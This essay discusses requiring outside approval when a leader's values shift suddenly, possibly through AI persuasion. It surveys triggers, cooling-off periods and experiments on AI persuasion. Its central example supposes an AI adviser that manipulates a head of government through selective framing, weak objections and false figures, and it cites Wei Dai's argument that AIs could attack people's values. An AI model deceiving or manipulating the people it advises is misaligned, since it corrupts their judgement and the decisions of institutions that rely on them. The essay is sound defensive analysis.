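# Requiring outside approval when a leader's values change suddenly

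## Why a leader's change of values might need outside approval

One safeguard is to require that orders based on a change in a leader's values take effect, or stay in effect, only if someone else approves them. Constitutions and company charters already require a second approval for many decisions because of their size or subject. The reason here is that leaders have begun to consult AI systems, which can change the opinions of people who talk with them, and an observer may be unable to tell whether a leader has learned something or been manipulated.

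A leader here is someone whose decisions commit an institution, such as a head of government or the chief executive of an AI company. A value shift is a change in what the leader holds to be good, right or important. It differs from a change in factual belief. A minister who cancels a vaccine order because the trial failed has learned a fact, but her values may not have changed. Ratification is approval by a person or body other than the leader, without which the leader's decision does not take effect or does not last. That person or body is the ratifier.

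### One decision with two possible histories

Suppose a head of government spends three weeks discussing long-term policy with an AI adviser. She has believed throughout her career that a government's first duty is to the people alive now. By the end of the three weeks, she is convinced that future generations count far more than she had thought, and she orders officials to move a third of the health budget to projects for people not yet born.

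In one possible history, the leader's values change because she has learned something. She asks her adviser why a death in eighty years should matter less than a death today, and can't find an answer she respects. She raises the best objections (that nobody knows what later people will need, and that they will probably be richer), but her view still changes. If she saw a full record of how her mind changed, she would stand by the change.

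In the other history, someone with access to the adviser wants the money to go where it is now going. The system tried one framing after another on her, kept the ones she warmed to and dropped the rest. It gave her only the weak objections, and several of its figures were false. If she saw the record of this, she would be appalled and want her old priorities back.

Her cabinet colleagues cannot tell these two histories apart. In both, she gives the same speech with the same sincerity because she believes she reasoned her way to the conclusion, so asking her would not help. Examining the conclusion would not help much either, because serious philosophers hold it for respectable reasons. A transcript of the three weeks would help, if anyone had it, but its reader would still have to judge whether the system left out an objection to mislead her or because the objection was poor.

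Manipulation is influence that changes a person's values by means they would reject if they understood them. Legitimate moral learning is a change of values through reasons, evidence or experience that the person would endorse on full reflection. Both definitions concern how the values changed, not whether the resulting view is true, so a manipulated leader may reach a true view by luck and an honest learner may reach a false one. Neither definition mentions intent, so an adviser built with the best motives can still manipulate a leader if it changes her values through a flaw in her thinking that she would disown. Both definitions also depend on what she would reject or endorse, which nobody can observe.

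### Wei Dai's argument that attack is easier than defence

In 2018, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety and decision theory, saw no reason to expect human values to be free of a known weakness of machine-learning systems. These systems go wrong on inputs unlike their training data and on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause an error. On this view, a person's values give sensible answers in a fairly small range of familiar situations and nearly random answers outside it.

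If that is right, even well-meaning AIs could do damage. They could give people power faster than those people develop morally. In trying to find out what a person most wants, they would in effect be searching for inputs that make that person's values fail. And while sincerely trying to help, they could produce extremely persuasive but wrong moral arguments for someone who asked for them, as the head of government in the example did.

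Dai also worried about deliberate attacks on people's values. Where many AIs serve many owners, each owner has a reason to use their AI to shift other people's values in ways that profit the owner, even if the others lose more than the owner gains. He thought the attacker has the easier job because an AI can learn by trial and error, checking whether the target now professes the intended values or acts in ways that benefit the attacker. The defender has no such measure of success, since nobody knows how to separate manipulation from useful information or honest discussion. Cutting off all outside contact would stop the attack, including contact with other people, who might pass on what an AI had told them, but it would greatly harm the person's own moral development.

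In the comments, Dai added that people who are sure of their values can tell their AI to block every message that might change those values, but people who think they may still have something to learn cannot. By the same reasoning, an open-minded leader is more exposed to such messages than a leader who is certain.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher then at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the analogy with machine learning was weaker than it looks. He argued that humans can reason explicitly and have some sense of what they do and do not know, which should help them notice when an argument is misleading them. He expected snap moral judgments to be horribly wrong in unfamiliar circumstances, but did not think it obvious that careful reasoning would be. Dai replied that explicit reasoning may converge on correct judgments given enough time and discussion with other friendly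 humans, but is often wrong in the short and even the medium run, and that perhaps only the small fraction of people who are especially good at it would get there at all. He granted that intuition and reasoning check each other, since a person feels confused when they disagree. The check fails when both err in the same direction, as in wishful thinking, or when a person is so confident in one that it overrides the other. It may be good enough against human persuaders much of the time (Dai counted Nazism and cults as exceptions) and still fail against something that optimises harder. Shah agreed on balance, but pointed out that human reasoning has generalised well to a world very unlike the one it evolved in, whereas image classifiers fail on inputs close to their training data.

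A commenter on a related post by Dai took the opposite view from Shah, suggesting that reflection is the dangerous part and gut feeling is the safety check. For example, gut feeling makes people reject a grand theory of society that calls for killing a whole class of people. Dai replied that gut feeling, too, is learned from a narrow set of cases. The budget order is a hard case for both of them because the leader's instincts were formed among living people and will tend to favor the patients on today's waiting list, whether or not the argument for future generations is sound.

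Another participant asked a more basic question: if a person's values are themselves the standard, what could make them wrong? Dai admitted that he had no formal account. He answered that when values give near-random output in an unfamiliar situation, it does not seem right to treat that output as what the person really values. This is an intuition, and a reader who rejects it will find the second history less worrying, although in that history she would still have been deceived about the figures.

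Dai conceded to Shah that reasoning can recover from bad arguments, given time and other people. An institution could provide both to a head of government who has had little of either after three weeks alone with an adviser.

### What experiments show about AI persuasion

When Dai wrote, persuasive AI was a conjecture. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues have since tested several leading AI systems against skilled human persuaders (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). They ran four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a UK policy stance from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes without being told whether it was a human or an AI, and rated the stance again. The researchers measured the persuasive effect as the shift in ratings relative to a control group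 that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

The strongest human opponents were 56 competitive debaters, all at least semi-finalists at a major international competition. They chose the policy stances themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes. They moved opinion by 8.3 points. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 8.2 points more than randomly recruited members of the public did. Among participants who began by opposing the stance, 48 per cent of those who talked with an AI came to support it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked with a human, depending on the group the human came from.

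Volume seems to explain most of the gap. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over debaters who had by then received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to nothing.

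Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Participants' suspicion that their partner had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of claims that were inaccurate. These are correlations across conversations, and the researchers did not assign some people to hear falsehoods and others the truth, but the results are what we would expect if Dai's argument is right. The study's methods show the same asymmetry. Three rating questions were enough to measure persuasion, while checking the claims required a separate process of extracting them and searching the web. Even that process could not have established whether a participant had changed their mind for good reasons.

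It is uncertain how far these results apply to a head of government. The participants were paid members of an online survey panel who chose to take part, and they were asked about ordinary policy questions, not the worth of future generations. The researchers had also instructed the AI systems to persuade. A leader may be harder to persuade because she has staff, briefings and long-held opinions, and the AI's lead was smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, against 7.0 among those who knew less). But this leader's conversations ran for three weeks, and nobody in the study had more than a few sessions on any one subject. The researchers leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, which matters because most of the effect of a single conversation faded within months.

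### Leaders who already consult chatbots

In October 2026, President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea posted answers from Google's chatbot on X, under the heading "I asked Gemini", that supported him in a political dispute. The opposition had objected to his having the heads of two investigative agencies attend Cabinet meetings, since those agencies might one day have to investigate him. According to the answers Lee posted, the objection contradicted the law that places the agencies under his authority. The Korea Times reported in *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (2026) that opposition politicians then put their own questions to Gemini and got warnings that attendance could damage the agencies' independence. One of them accused Lee of framing his question to get the answer he wanted. His office replied that he had used Gemini to check facts about laws, not to ask how to govern.

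The public knows about the episode only because Lee disclosed it. When reporters asked President Donald Trump how he used AI, he said he did not want to tell them, according to The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (2026). However, *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a report in *Time* that Trump spent hours in December 2025 questioning Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, and asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. An official who was present recalled Grok answering that many would probably celebrate. Trump ordered the capture the following month. In this account, which rests on one unnamed official, he asked for a prediction, not for advice on whether to act.

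Not all ministers use chatbots for their work. Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026) reports that Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and its AI minister had not used them for ministerial business since taking office, although Kendall's predecessor had asked ChatGPT for policy advice.

None of these cases is a value shift. The questions were about law, policy and how crowds were likely to behave, and no one has shown that a chatbot changed what any of these people care about. The cases do show that a channel for such influence exists at the highest level of government and that outsiders usually cannot see into it. They also show the limits of the usual reassurance that a human still makes the decision. The Business Times' *AI won’t replace the president. It might govern our decisions*, an opinion column on the Lee affair, points out that AI can sway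 that human's judgment.

### Four outcomes and four safeguards

Nobody outside can tell the two histories apart, so a safeguard can't depend on knowing which one occurred. There are four possible outcomes.

| | The decision goes through | The safeguard stops it |
|---|---|---|
| The leader was manipulated | False pass | Manipulation fails |
| The leader had learned something | Learning takes effect | False block |

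In the example, a false pass would cut hospitals' money by a third because someone tampered with an adviser. After a false block, people not yet born would still be given too little weight, even though a head of government had seen the mistake and tried to correct it. The false block is easy to overlook because nobody will publicize it.

A little arithmetic shows what a safeguard has to achieve. Let *p* be the share of sudden value shifts that come from manipulation. Suppose that the safeguard stops a fraction *m* of the manipulated decisions and a fraction *k* of the learned ones, that stopping a manipulated decision averts a harm *H*, and that stopping a learned one forfeits a good *L*. Leaving aside the cost of delay, the safeguard does more good than harm when

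*p* × *m* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *k* × *L*.

If the approval requirement stops manipulated and learned changes equally often, *m* and *k* cancel, and making it stricter only enlarges whatever net good or harm it was already doing. If one shift in ten is due to manipulation, *H* must then be more than nine times *L* for the requirement to do more good than harm. If it stops manipulated changes twice as often as learned ones, *H* only has to be more than four and a half times *L*. No one knows the true value of *p*, so these figures are only illustrations. They suggest that even a safeguard that doesn't try to tell the two kinds of change apart should, if possible, stop bad arguments more often than good ones. Dai's concession about time and other people gives some reason to hope that it could.

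The four safeguards use those two resources in different ways. A cooling-off period delays a decision from taking effect for a fixed time, during which the leader can withdraw it. A two-person rule requires a second authorised person to agree before anyone carries out the act. Approval by a wider body puts the decision to a cabinet, legislature or board, which may be able to block it permanently or may have only a delaying veto, which postpones it. Advisory AIs give the leader or the ratifiers separate assessments but have no vote. They come from different developers, on the theory that whoever has corrupted one system may not have reached the others.

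Any of these can allow provisional action, in which the leader acts at once in a reversible way and the act lapses unless a ratifier later approves it. The head of government might move a small part of the money this year on those terms. All of them also need a trigger, a rule that determines which decisions must go through the safeguard. It is much easier to write a rule that covers moving a third of a health budget than one that covers a change in the leader's values.

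## Deciding which changes need approval

A safeguard needs a trigger even if it doesn't try to diagnose manipulation, and the trigger can refer only to public acts, such as an order, a budget or a contract. In the budget example, the act is the instruction to move a third of the health budget, which everyone in the finance ministry can see.

A trigger based on the leader's actions will catch some decisions unrelated to a change of values, and it will miss a change of values until the leader acts on it. Companies, parliaments and courts already use three kinds of trigger for other purposes: a list of reserved decisions, a comparison with a recorded baseline, and a limit on speed.

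### A list of reserved decisions

The simplest trigger is a list, written in advance, of decisions that the leader may not make alone. The BVCA, Britain's trade association for private equity and venture capital, includes two such lists in its model shareholders' agreement. A company that signs the agreement needs the consent of an investor majority to amend its articles (its constitution) or sell the business. The company also needs the consent of a director appointed by the investors to make a material change to the nature of the business or any change to the budget or business plan.

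A government could have a similar list. If it covered any transfer of more than a tenth of a department's budget, the head of government's order for such a transfer would need approval as soon as she gave it, whatever her reasons. The finance official who releases the money could invoke the rule by refusing to pay until the approval arrived. Under the BVCA's model, an investor can bring a claim for a breach only with the consent of an investor majority. This stops a single disgruntled investor from abusing the list, but it also means that nobody can enforce the list if the majority chooses to ignore a breach.

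The list works only if there is a record of what the leader is doing. The BVCA's draft therefore requires the company to send investors regular accounts comparing results with the budget, along with the minutes and papers of every board meeting. If the company does not, the investors can send in accountants at its expense.

British company law requires shareholders to approve some deals between a company and its directors, even without any finding of bad faith. Section 190 of the Companies Act 2006, *Substantial property transactions*, applies when a director buys a substantial non-cash asset from the company or sells one to it. Under the next section, *Meaning of “substantial”*, an asset is substantial if it is worth more than £100,000, or if it is worth more than £5,000 and more than 10 per cent of the company's asset value. If the shareholders have not approved the deal, the company can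 rescind it, as the law firm Macfarlanes' *Transacting with directors* explains.

A list of changes that need approval can miss ones that nobody foresaw. The head of government could leave the budget alone but tell hospitals to put research ahead of treatment, which may not be on the list. A broad phrase such as "material change" closes some of these gaps, but then someone has to decide what is material. A long list also catches a lot of routine business. The BVCA suggests considering a shorter one for early-stage investments.

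### Departure from a recorded baseline

A trigger can also depend on whether a decision departs from what the leader or the institution had committed to in a manifesto, a mission statement or earlier orders. This comes closer to the idea of a value shift because it measures how far the leader has moved from her earlier position. If her manifesto promised to protect hospital spending, an order to cut it is plainly a departure, and the ratifiers or the opposition could invoke the trigger by citing the promise.

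The House of Lords, the unelected chamber of the British parliament, has used manifestos in roughly this way since 1945. By convention, it does not reject a government bill at second reading (the main debate on the bill's principle) if the elected chamber has passed it and it carries out a manifesto promise. A measure that was not in the manifesto lacks this protection. The line is hard to draw, as Bruno shows in *The Salisbury-Addison Convention*, a set of briefing papers for peers. In 2006, a parliamentary committee gave up trying to define a "manifesto bill" because manifestos had become so long and complex that officials often could not trace a law back to a promise. The committee also found that the Lords usually gave any government bill a second reading, whether or not it came from a manifesto, so the distinction now makes little difference.

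Bruno also quotes the Wakeham Report, an inquiry into reform of the Lords, which objected to giving manifestos any formal weight because hardly any voters read them and thinking on any issue develops. A bill in the third or fourth year of a parliament may therefore differ from the original promise, and the report called it unreasonable to protect that bill less than one closer to the manifesto's text. This is a serious objection to any baseline, since leaders often have good reasons for reversing their election programmes. It has less force when a departure only means that someone else must review the decision, although ratifiers may come to count the departure itself against the leader.

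American courts use an agency's earlier policies as the baseline. A court first asks whether the agency has changed an existing policy. If it has, the court asks whether the agency showed that it knew it was changing course and gave good reasons. The agency must also consider anyone who had seriously relied on the old policy, which in the budget example would include hospitals that had hired staff. The U.S. Supreme Court called this the change-in-position doctrine in a 2025 case about the Food and Drug Administration. The Yale Journal on Regulation notes that an agency generally does not have to justify a change more fully than it would a new policy.

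A baseline fails when the record is vague or doesn't cover the issue. If the manifesto contained only a promise of "a healthier nation", both the old budget and the new one fit it. Many company mission statements are at least as broad.

### A speed threshold

The third trigger divides the size of a change by the time it took. For example, the rule might require approval before more than 10 per cent of a department's budget moves within twelve months. The head of government's order moves 33 per cent at once, so an auditor could invoke the trigger using only simple arithmetic and a dated series of budgets.

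American rules on weapons spending contain a trigger of this sort. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025), the Department of Defense must send Congress a quarterly report on a major programme if its cost rose by 15 per cent or more in the last quarter, or if a major milestone slipped by six months or more.

The argument for monitoring the speed of changes rests on Wei Dai's concession that reasoning recovers from bad arguments given time and discussion with other people, since a sudden change has had little of either. But many of the most serious decisions, such as recognising a foreign state or releasing a powerful AI model, can't be measured as a rate, so they would have to be listed as needing approval. Where a rate can be measured, leaders could avoid approval by staying just below the threshold.

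### Large changes made in small steps

Suppose the head of government moves 8 per cent of the original health budget elsewhere each year. After four years she has moved 32 per cent, almost the full third she wanted, without ever triggering the 10 per cent rule. A patient manipulator could lead her to do this without her knowing there was a plan. Measuring changes against a baseline does not prevent this if she can update the baseline, because each year's budget then becomes the standard for the next.

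The usual reply is to measure the total change from a fixed baseline. Approval is required once the share of the health budget going to living patients has fallen by more than a set limit since she took office, however many steps the fall took. With a limit of 20 percentage points and cuts of 8 points a year, approval is required in the third year, when the total reaches 24. Section 190 similarly treats a series of deals as one deal with their combined value.

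A limit on change can be evaded if its baseline can be reset, as happened with the American rules on weapons costs. The Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982 requires the Department of Defense to tell Congress when the unit cost of a major programme has risen too far. The limit used to be 15 per cent above the current estimate, and programmes could avoid it by adopting a new estimate shortly before they reached it, according to a Department of Defense glossary. In its defence act for fiscal year 2006, Congress added a second limit of 30 per cent above the original estimate. This put eleven more programmes in breach, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*.

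After a more serious breach, at 25 per cent above the current estimate or 50 per cent above the original, the Secretary of Defense must end the programme or certify that it should continue. The department may revise the original estimate only after a breach of this size. A trigger for leaders could work the same way, with the baseline moving only when ratifiers have approved a change. If the baseline stayed fixed after approval, a head of government who had passed the limit would need approval for every further step, including steps that followed from a change the ratifiers had already accepted.

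The starting date for measuring change matters too. The audit office of the US Congress counted 74 breaches in 47 programmes since 1997, with more in years when the law or the administration had changed (GAO 2011). A new head of government will depart from her predecessor's record on many subjects without having changed her own mind, so her baseline should be what she stood for on taking office.

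A fixed baseline also flags slow, honest learning. Another leader might spend six years visiting hospitals, reading the evidence and arguing with people who disagree, moving 4 per cent of the budget each year as her view develops. She would also pass the limit, even though she has already had the time and outside input that the safeguards are meant to provide. A threshold based on speed would not have required her to seek approval. Adjusting the limit doesn't solve this, because slow manipulation and slow learning can produce identical budgets.

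Blameless decisions have also breached Nunn-McCurdy limits. The Department of Defense cut its order for one type of small bomb from 24,000 to 12,600 because it expected to use fewer. The price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000. But the formula spreads the programme's fixed costs over the number bought, so the official unit cost rose by 17 per cent, which put the programme in breach. Congress later softened the consequences of the more serious breaches when a change in quantity had caused them. To use this exception, the Secretary of Defense must explain that rising costs, delays or technical trouble were not the reason for the change. The rule therefore now depends partly on the department's motives, as well as on arithmetic. If a leader's trigger had an exception for honest changes of mind, it would also depend partly on motive.

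### New findings, emergencies and concealment

A leader can present a change of values as a change of fact. Officials who compare benefits at different dates often use a discount rate, which shrinks a benefit by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 3 per cent a year, a life saved in eighty years counts for about 9 per cent of a life saved today. At 1 per cent, it counts for about 45 per cent. The rate can reflect both a forecast that later people will be richer and a moral view that they matter less. A head of government could lower the rate because she now cares more about later people, but announce, perhaps sincerely, that new growth forecasts had made it necessary.

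A trigger that exempts changes based on new evidence would therefore miss many of the changes it was meant to catch. It is safer to apply the trigger to the act, whatever explanation the leader gives. A minister who cancels a large enough vaccine order after a failed trial would then need approval even though her values have not changed, but her ratifiers should be able to agree quickly.

Emergencies cause the same kind of error under more pressure. In an epidemic, the head of government might move a third of the health budget to vaccines within a week out of her long-standing concern for living patients. A speed threshold and most lists would require approval for this. An emergency exemption would help her, but it would also help anyone who could persuade her that an emergency existed, and the adviser in the second history had already given her false figures. Letting her act provisionally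 while she awaits approval can at least reduce the delay.

Finally, a leader who knows that openly changing her mind will trigger a review may hide the change. She may keep giving her old speeches while acting on her new view, leaving hospital posts empty and promoting officials who agree with her. Something similar seems to have happened under Nunn-McCurdy. The Congressional Research Service cites a media report that the Marine Corps cut its planned purchase of an attack helicopter from 105 to 58, and that the programme manager said this was to avoid a serious breach. Congress lost information it needed for the budget. A leader's colleagues would also lose the chance to argue with her, which the review was meant to give them.

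One remedy is to make hiding a change riskier than disclosing it. Under the change-in-position doctrine, an agency that does not acknowledge a change of policy weakens its own case in court. Ratifiers could likewise be allowed to reopen a change that the leader had not declared, much as a company can rescind a director's unapproved deal. This would give a leader who knows she has changed her mind a reason to say so, but it would not help if her values had shifted without her noticing.

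### How many reviews would concern honest changes

Suppose leaders reverse policy 100 times and 5 of those reversals result from manipulation. An approval trigger flags 4 of those 5 and 19 of the other 95.

| | Caught by the trigger | Not caught | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Honest | 19 | 76 | 95 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

The trigger is four times as likely to catch a manipulated reversal as an honest one, but 19 of the 23 reviews concern honest reversals because there were so many more of them. For manipulated reversals to make up even half of the reviews, the trigger could catch no more than 4 of the 95 honest ones.

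The trigger still helps, because manipulated decisions make up 17 per cent of the reviews but only 5 per cent of all reversals. If the ratifiers refused a random half of the decisions they reviewed, they would on average stop 2 manipulated decisions and 9.5 honest ones. Leaving aside the harm from delay, the safeguard would do more good than harm if stopping a manipulated decision prevented more than 4.75 times as much harm as stopping an honest one caused. If the trigger selected both kinds at the same rate, stopping a manipulated decision would have to prevent more than 19 times as much.

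The 4 and the 19 are assumptions, and may be generous. A trigger that cannot detect manipulation will flag manipulated reversals at a higher rate than honest ones only if they tend to be larger, faster, or further from the leader's record. That is plausible when the manipulator is in a hurry, but much less so when the manipulator has read the rule and can avoid triggering it.

Ratifiers who assumed that a review meant someone had improperly influenced the leader would be wrong about five times in six. They would do better to treat reviews as routine and ask whether the decision is good. Leaders would also have less reason to hide a change of mind if reviews were not treated as accusations.

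### Judging the leader instead of the decision

Section 4 of the US Constitution's Twenty-fifth Amendment, which nobody has ever invoked, does require a judgement about the person. It lets the vice president and a majority of the heads of the main government departments declare in writing that the president is "unable to discharge the powers and duties of his office". The vice president takes over those powers at once. The president can contest the declaration, and if the vice president and a majority of the department heads reaffirm it within four days, Congress has 21 days to decide. The president gets the powers back unless two-thirds of each chamber votes against him.

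The Constitution does not define "unable". In Just Security's *How the Twenty-Fifth Amendment Applies Today* (2026), lawyers from a Yale Law School clinic argue that officials who consult medical experts could infer a medical inability from a documented pattern of highly erratic decisions, without waiting for a formal diagnosis. But the lawyers do not think the word covers policy disputes. Senator Birch Bayh, the amendment's main author, made the same point while it was being debated, telling a colleague that an unpopular decision would not make a president "unable", according to an explainer on the history site Bunk.

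Section 4 would be little use against manipulation like that in the budget example, because the head of government is lucid and gives coherent reasons for her order. If her colleagues looked for signs of incapacity, the most striking would be that she had suddenly abandoned a view she had held throughout her career. They would see the same sign in the version of the example where she changed her mind because she had learned something.

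The three triggers don't require her colleagues to judge her state of mind. They have to establish only that she has moved a third of a budget, and she keeps her office and all her other powers while they consider it. Because she has much less to lose, the threshold can be far lower than two-thirds of both chambers. The drawback is that a manipulated leader stays in charge, and the safeguard has to catch each of her later decisions separately.

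## Cooling-off periods

When a cooling-off period applies to the head of government's budget order, the finance ministry records the date and pays out nothing under the order until the period ends. If she changes her mind before then, she withdraws the order and the old budget stands. Nobody else has to agree at any stage, so the wait helps only if her judgement is better by the end of it than when she issued the order.

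A cooling-off period might help for three reasons. A strong emotion behind the leader's decision may fade; anger, for example, can subside in minutes or days. The effect of persuasion may wear off, even if she was calm throughout, though this seems to take weeks or months. Or critics and new facts may reach her, which takes as long as critics need to learn of the order and check its figures. Anyone writing such a rule therefore has to decide what the wait is for before choosing its length.

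### Waiting for emotion to fade

Economists have used the ultimatum game to study the effect of delay. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. People often reject low offers even though they would get more money by accepting, and anger at the unfairness seems to be part of the reason.

In *Let me sleep on it*, Grimm and Mengel (2010) had 168 students at Maastricht University play the ultimatum game for €10. Half of the responders answered as soon as they saw the offer, and the other half saw it, then spent about ten minutes on a questionnaire before answering. Acceptance of €1 offers was zero without the wait and 66 per cent with it, and acceptance of €2 offers was 16 per cent without it and 75 per cent with it. The wait made no clear difference to acceptance of higher offers. The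 questionnaire's topic, which was favourite colours, intelligence-test puzzles or social justice, didn't seem to matter. The exact percentages are unreliable because each condition had only 42 responders, and only some of them received low offers.

A much larger experiment found a weaker effect. Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, recruited 1,250 people online. Proposers could offer either an even split of ten units or a split of eight for themselves and two for the responder. Responders gave a first answer, then learned that they could revise it through a link emailed 24 hours later. Some pairs played for cash and others for tickets, worth €1 each on average, in a lottery with six prizes of €500. Over the day, rejections of the uneven split fell from 27.7 to 20.5 per cent among responders playing for lottery tickets, but only from 42.6 to 39.4 per cent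 among those playing for cash. Nine of the cash players switched to accepting and six switched to rejecting.

The cash players and the lottery players reported similar levels of anger. Oechssler and his co-authors think the chance of a large prize gave people a stronger reason to think again. If so, a delay does little unless the person has a motive to reconsider. The head of government has a great deal at stake, but she may not feel there is anything to reconsider. In both histories an argument convinced her, and she was never in a temper that she could later recognise.

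Neither experiment shows that the later decision was better. One participant told Oechssler and colleagues that he had first wanted to get back at the proposer, then reasoned his way to a different decision. Another wrote that the second time he had thought only of himself. People may turn down an unfair offer at their own expense out of spite or to stand up for fairness. Grimm and Mengel ask which of the two decisions shows what people really prefer. The same question arises for a leader, because a wait can weaken pity as well as anger. If she changed her mind about flood defences after visiting a flooded village, her pity might fade during the wait, along with what she learned from it.

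Handgun laws are a clearer case, since few people doubt that someone who buys a gun in a rage would do better to wait. Many American states have at some time made buyers wait, typically two to seven days, before they receive a handgun. The seller does not have to work out which buyers are angry. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) covers every change in these laws between 1970 and 2014. It compares trends in gun deaths in the states that changed their laws with trends elsewhere, and estimates that waiting periods cut gun homicides by about 17 per cent.

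States that adopt a waiting period might differ from other states in ways that also reduce violence. The researchers therefore looked separately at the Brady Act, a federal law that in 1994 imposed a five-day wait on 19 states that had not chosen one. The estimate was again 17 per cent. Homicides by other means did not change significantly, so people do not seem to have turned to other weapons.

The results for suicide were less stable. Luca and colleagues estimated that waiting periods reduced gun suicides by 7 to 11 per cent, but the estimate did not hold up when they allowed each state its own underlying trend. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults*, however, cites research indicating that waiting periods may reduce firearm suicides, and describes the evidence on homicides as limited. *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* cites a literature review that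 found "moderate evidence" of fewer firearm suicides. There is more agreement that a short wait saves some lives than on whether it prevents homicides, suicides or both.

A wait of about a week would probably be enough if emotion were the only concern. But while an angry gun buyer doesn't usually spend that week talking to someone who wants to keep him angry, the head of government may well keep talking to her adviser.

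### Why people rarely withdraw

A cooling-off period doesn't help people who never think of using it. American rules give consumers three days to cancel certain contracts. Jeff Sovern, a law professor, surveyed businesses that have to offer this right and found that few customers used it (*Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, 2014). Only five of the businesses reported losing more than 10 per cent of their customers to cancellation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Consumers rarely use the right to cancel a contract* (2014). One reason Sovern gives is that customers often don't realise they want to cancel until the three days are over.

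Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024) mentions a more favourable explanation for low use. Businesses that know their customers can cancel may offer better deals, so fewer customers want to. A waiting period for leaders might work similarly. Someone who planned to manipulate the head of government with figures that would be disproved within a fortnight might not bother, so nobody would see her withdraw an order. Low use is therefore weak evidence that a cooling-off period has failed, although it is no evidence that it has worked.

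Whether people reconsider seems to depend partly on how they are told they can. The Inquirer reports that businesses that explained the right to cancel both aloud and in writing were more than twice as likely to see cancellations as those that gave only written notice. Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* reports that customers with a cooling-off period did not change their minds even when they had a better alternative. Around 30 per cent responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in. In the ultimatum experiment with the 24-hour wait, everyone received an email with a link, and about 93 per cent of the responders with an unfair offer returned to the decision page.

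A leader's order should probably lapse at the end of the cooling-off period unless she signs it again. An official could bring her the original order and the strongest objections to it, and ask whether she still wants it. If the order took effect automatically, she would have to remember to stop it while busy with other work. Signing twice is still easy, and a busy or proud leader may do it without rereading anything. But an order she has forgotten or quietly regrets would no longer take effect by default.

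### How long persuasion lasts

If the adviser persuaded the head of government with calm arguments and false figures, and she was never angry or moved, whether a waiting period helps depends partly on how quickly such persuasion wears off.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in their experiments on AI persuasion. Of those who had discussed political issues, 2,782 rated the same issues again, five to ten months after the conversation. Among these people, a conversation with an AI had originally moved opinion by 12.9 points relative to the control group, but the effect had fallen to 1.9 points by the follow-up. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

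The researchers found the same pattern in behaviour. In another experiment, an AI asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and they gave about 21 pence more than people who had chatted about something unrelated. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants a new £1, again let them choose how much to donate, and could no longer detect any effect of the earlier conversation. They had registered their plans in advance for the main experiments but not for these follow-ups, though they analysed both with the same statistical models.

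An earlier set of experiments by an overlapping team measured persuasion after a shorter wait. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate persuasive effect of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained after one month.

These two sets of results suggest that roughly half of the change in opinion would remain after two weeks. About 40 per cent remained after a month. At a constant rate of fading, only about 0.01 per cent would be left after ten months, but the later study found about 14 per cent left, and most of its participants had waited about that long. Persuasion therefore seems to fade quickly at first and then much more slowly. At two weeks, more than 40 per cent should remain, but less than the 63 per cent (the square root of 0.4) that a constant rate would leave. The two studies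 used different AI systems and different participants, so the true figure could easily lie outside this range.

However, the head of government's changed view of how much future people matter is a moral judgement rather than an opinion about a particular policy. Two experiments on moral judgement found less fading.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a scale from 1 to 9. A chatbot then argued for a more lenient view of acts the participant had rated above the midpoint and a stricter view of those rated below it. After the conversations about leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and about two weeks later it was 6.8 among the 47 people who came back. After the conversations about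 strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 at the follow-up, although this comparison covers only 26 people. The researchers describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the change during that period was not statistically significant in either direction.

The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, but extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people rate the same thing twice. The comparison scenarios don't fully control for this drift, because their ratings averaged about 5.4 and had much less room to move. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation.

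Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people judge 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, each participant discussed the dilemmas with one of two chatbots, one instructed to reason from strict moral rules (a deontological view) and the other from whatever does the most good overall (a utilitarian view). Each chatbot moved people towards its own principle, and both shifts were still present when participants judged the dilemmas alone again two weeks later. The shift had partly faded in the group that talked with the rule-based chatbot, while any fading in the utilitarian group was too small to be statistically significant.

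Participants in both studies judged cases they had already discussed, so some may have remembered their answers and repeated them. The samples could also have been too small to detect a moderate decline. Neither study followed people for more than about two weeks, so we can't tell whether shifts in moral judgement eventually fade as much as shifts in political opinion do.

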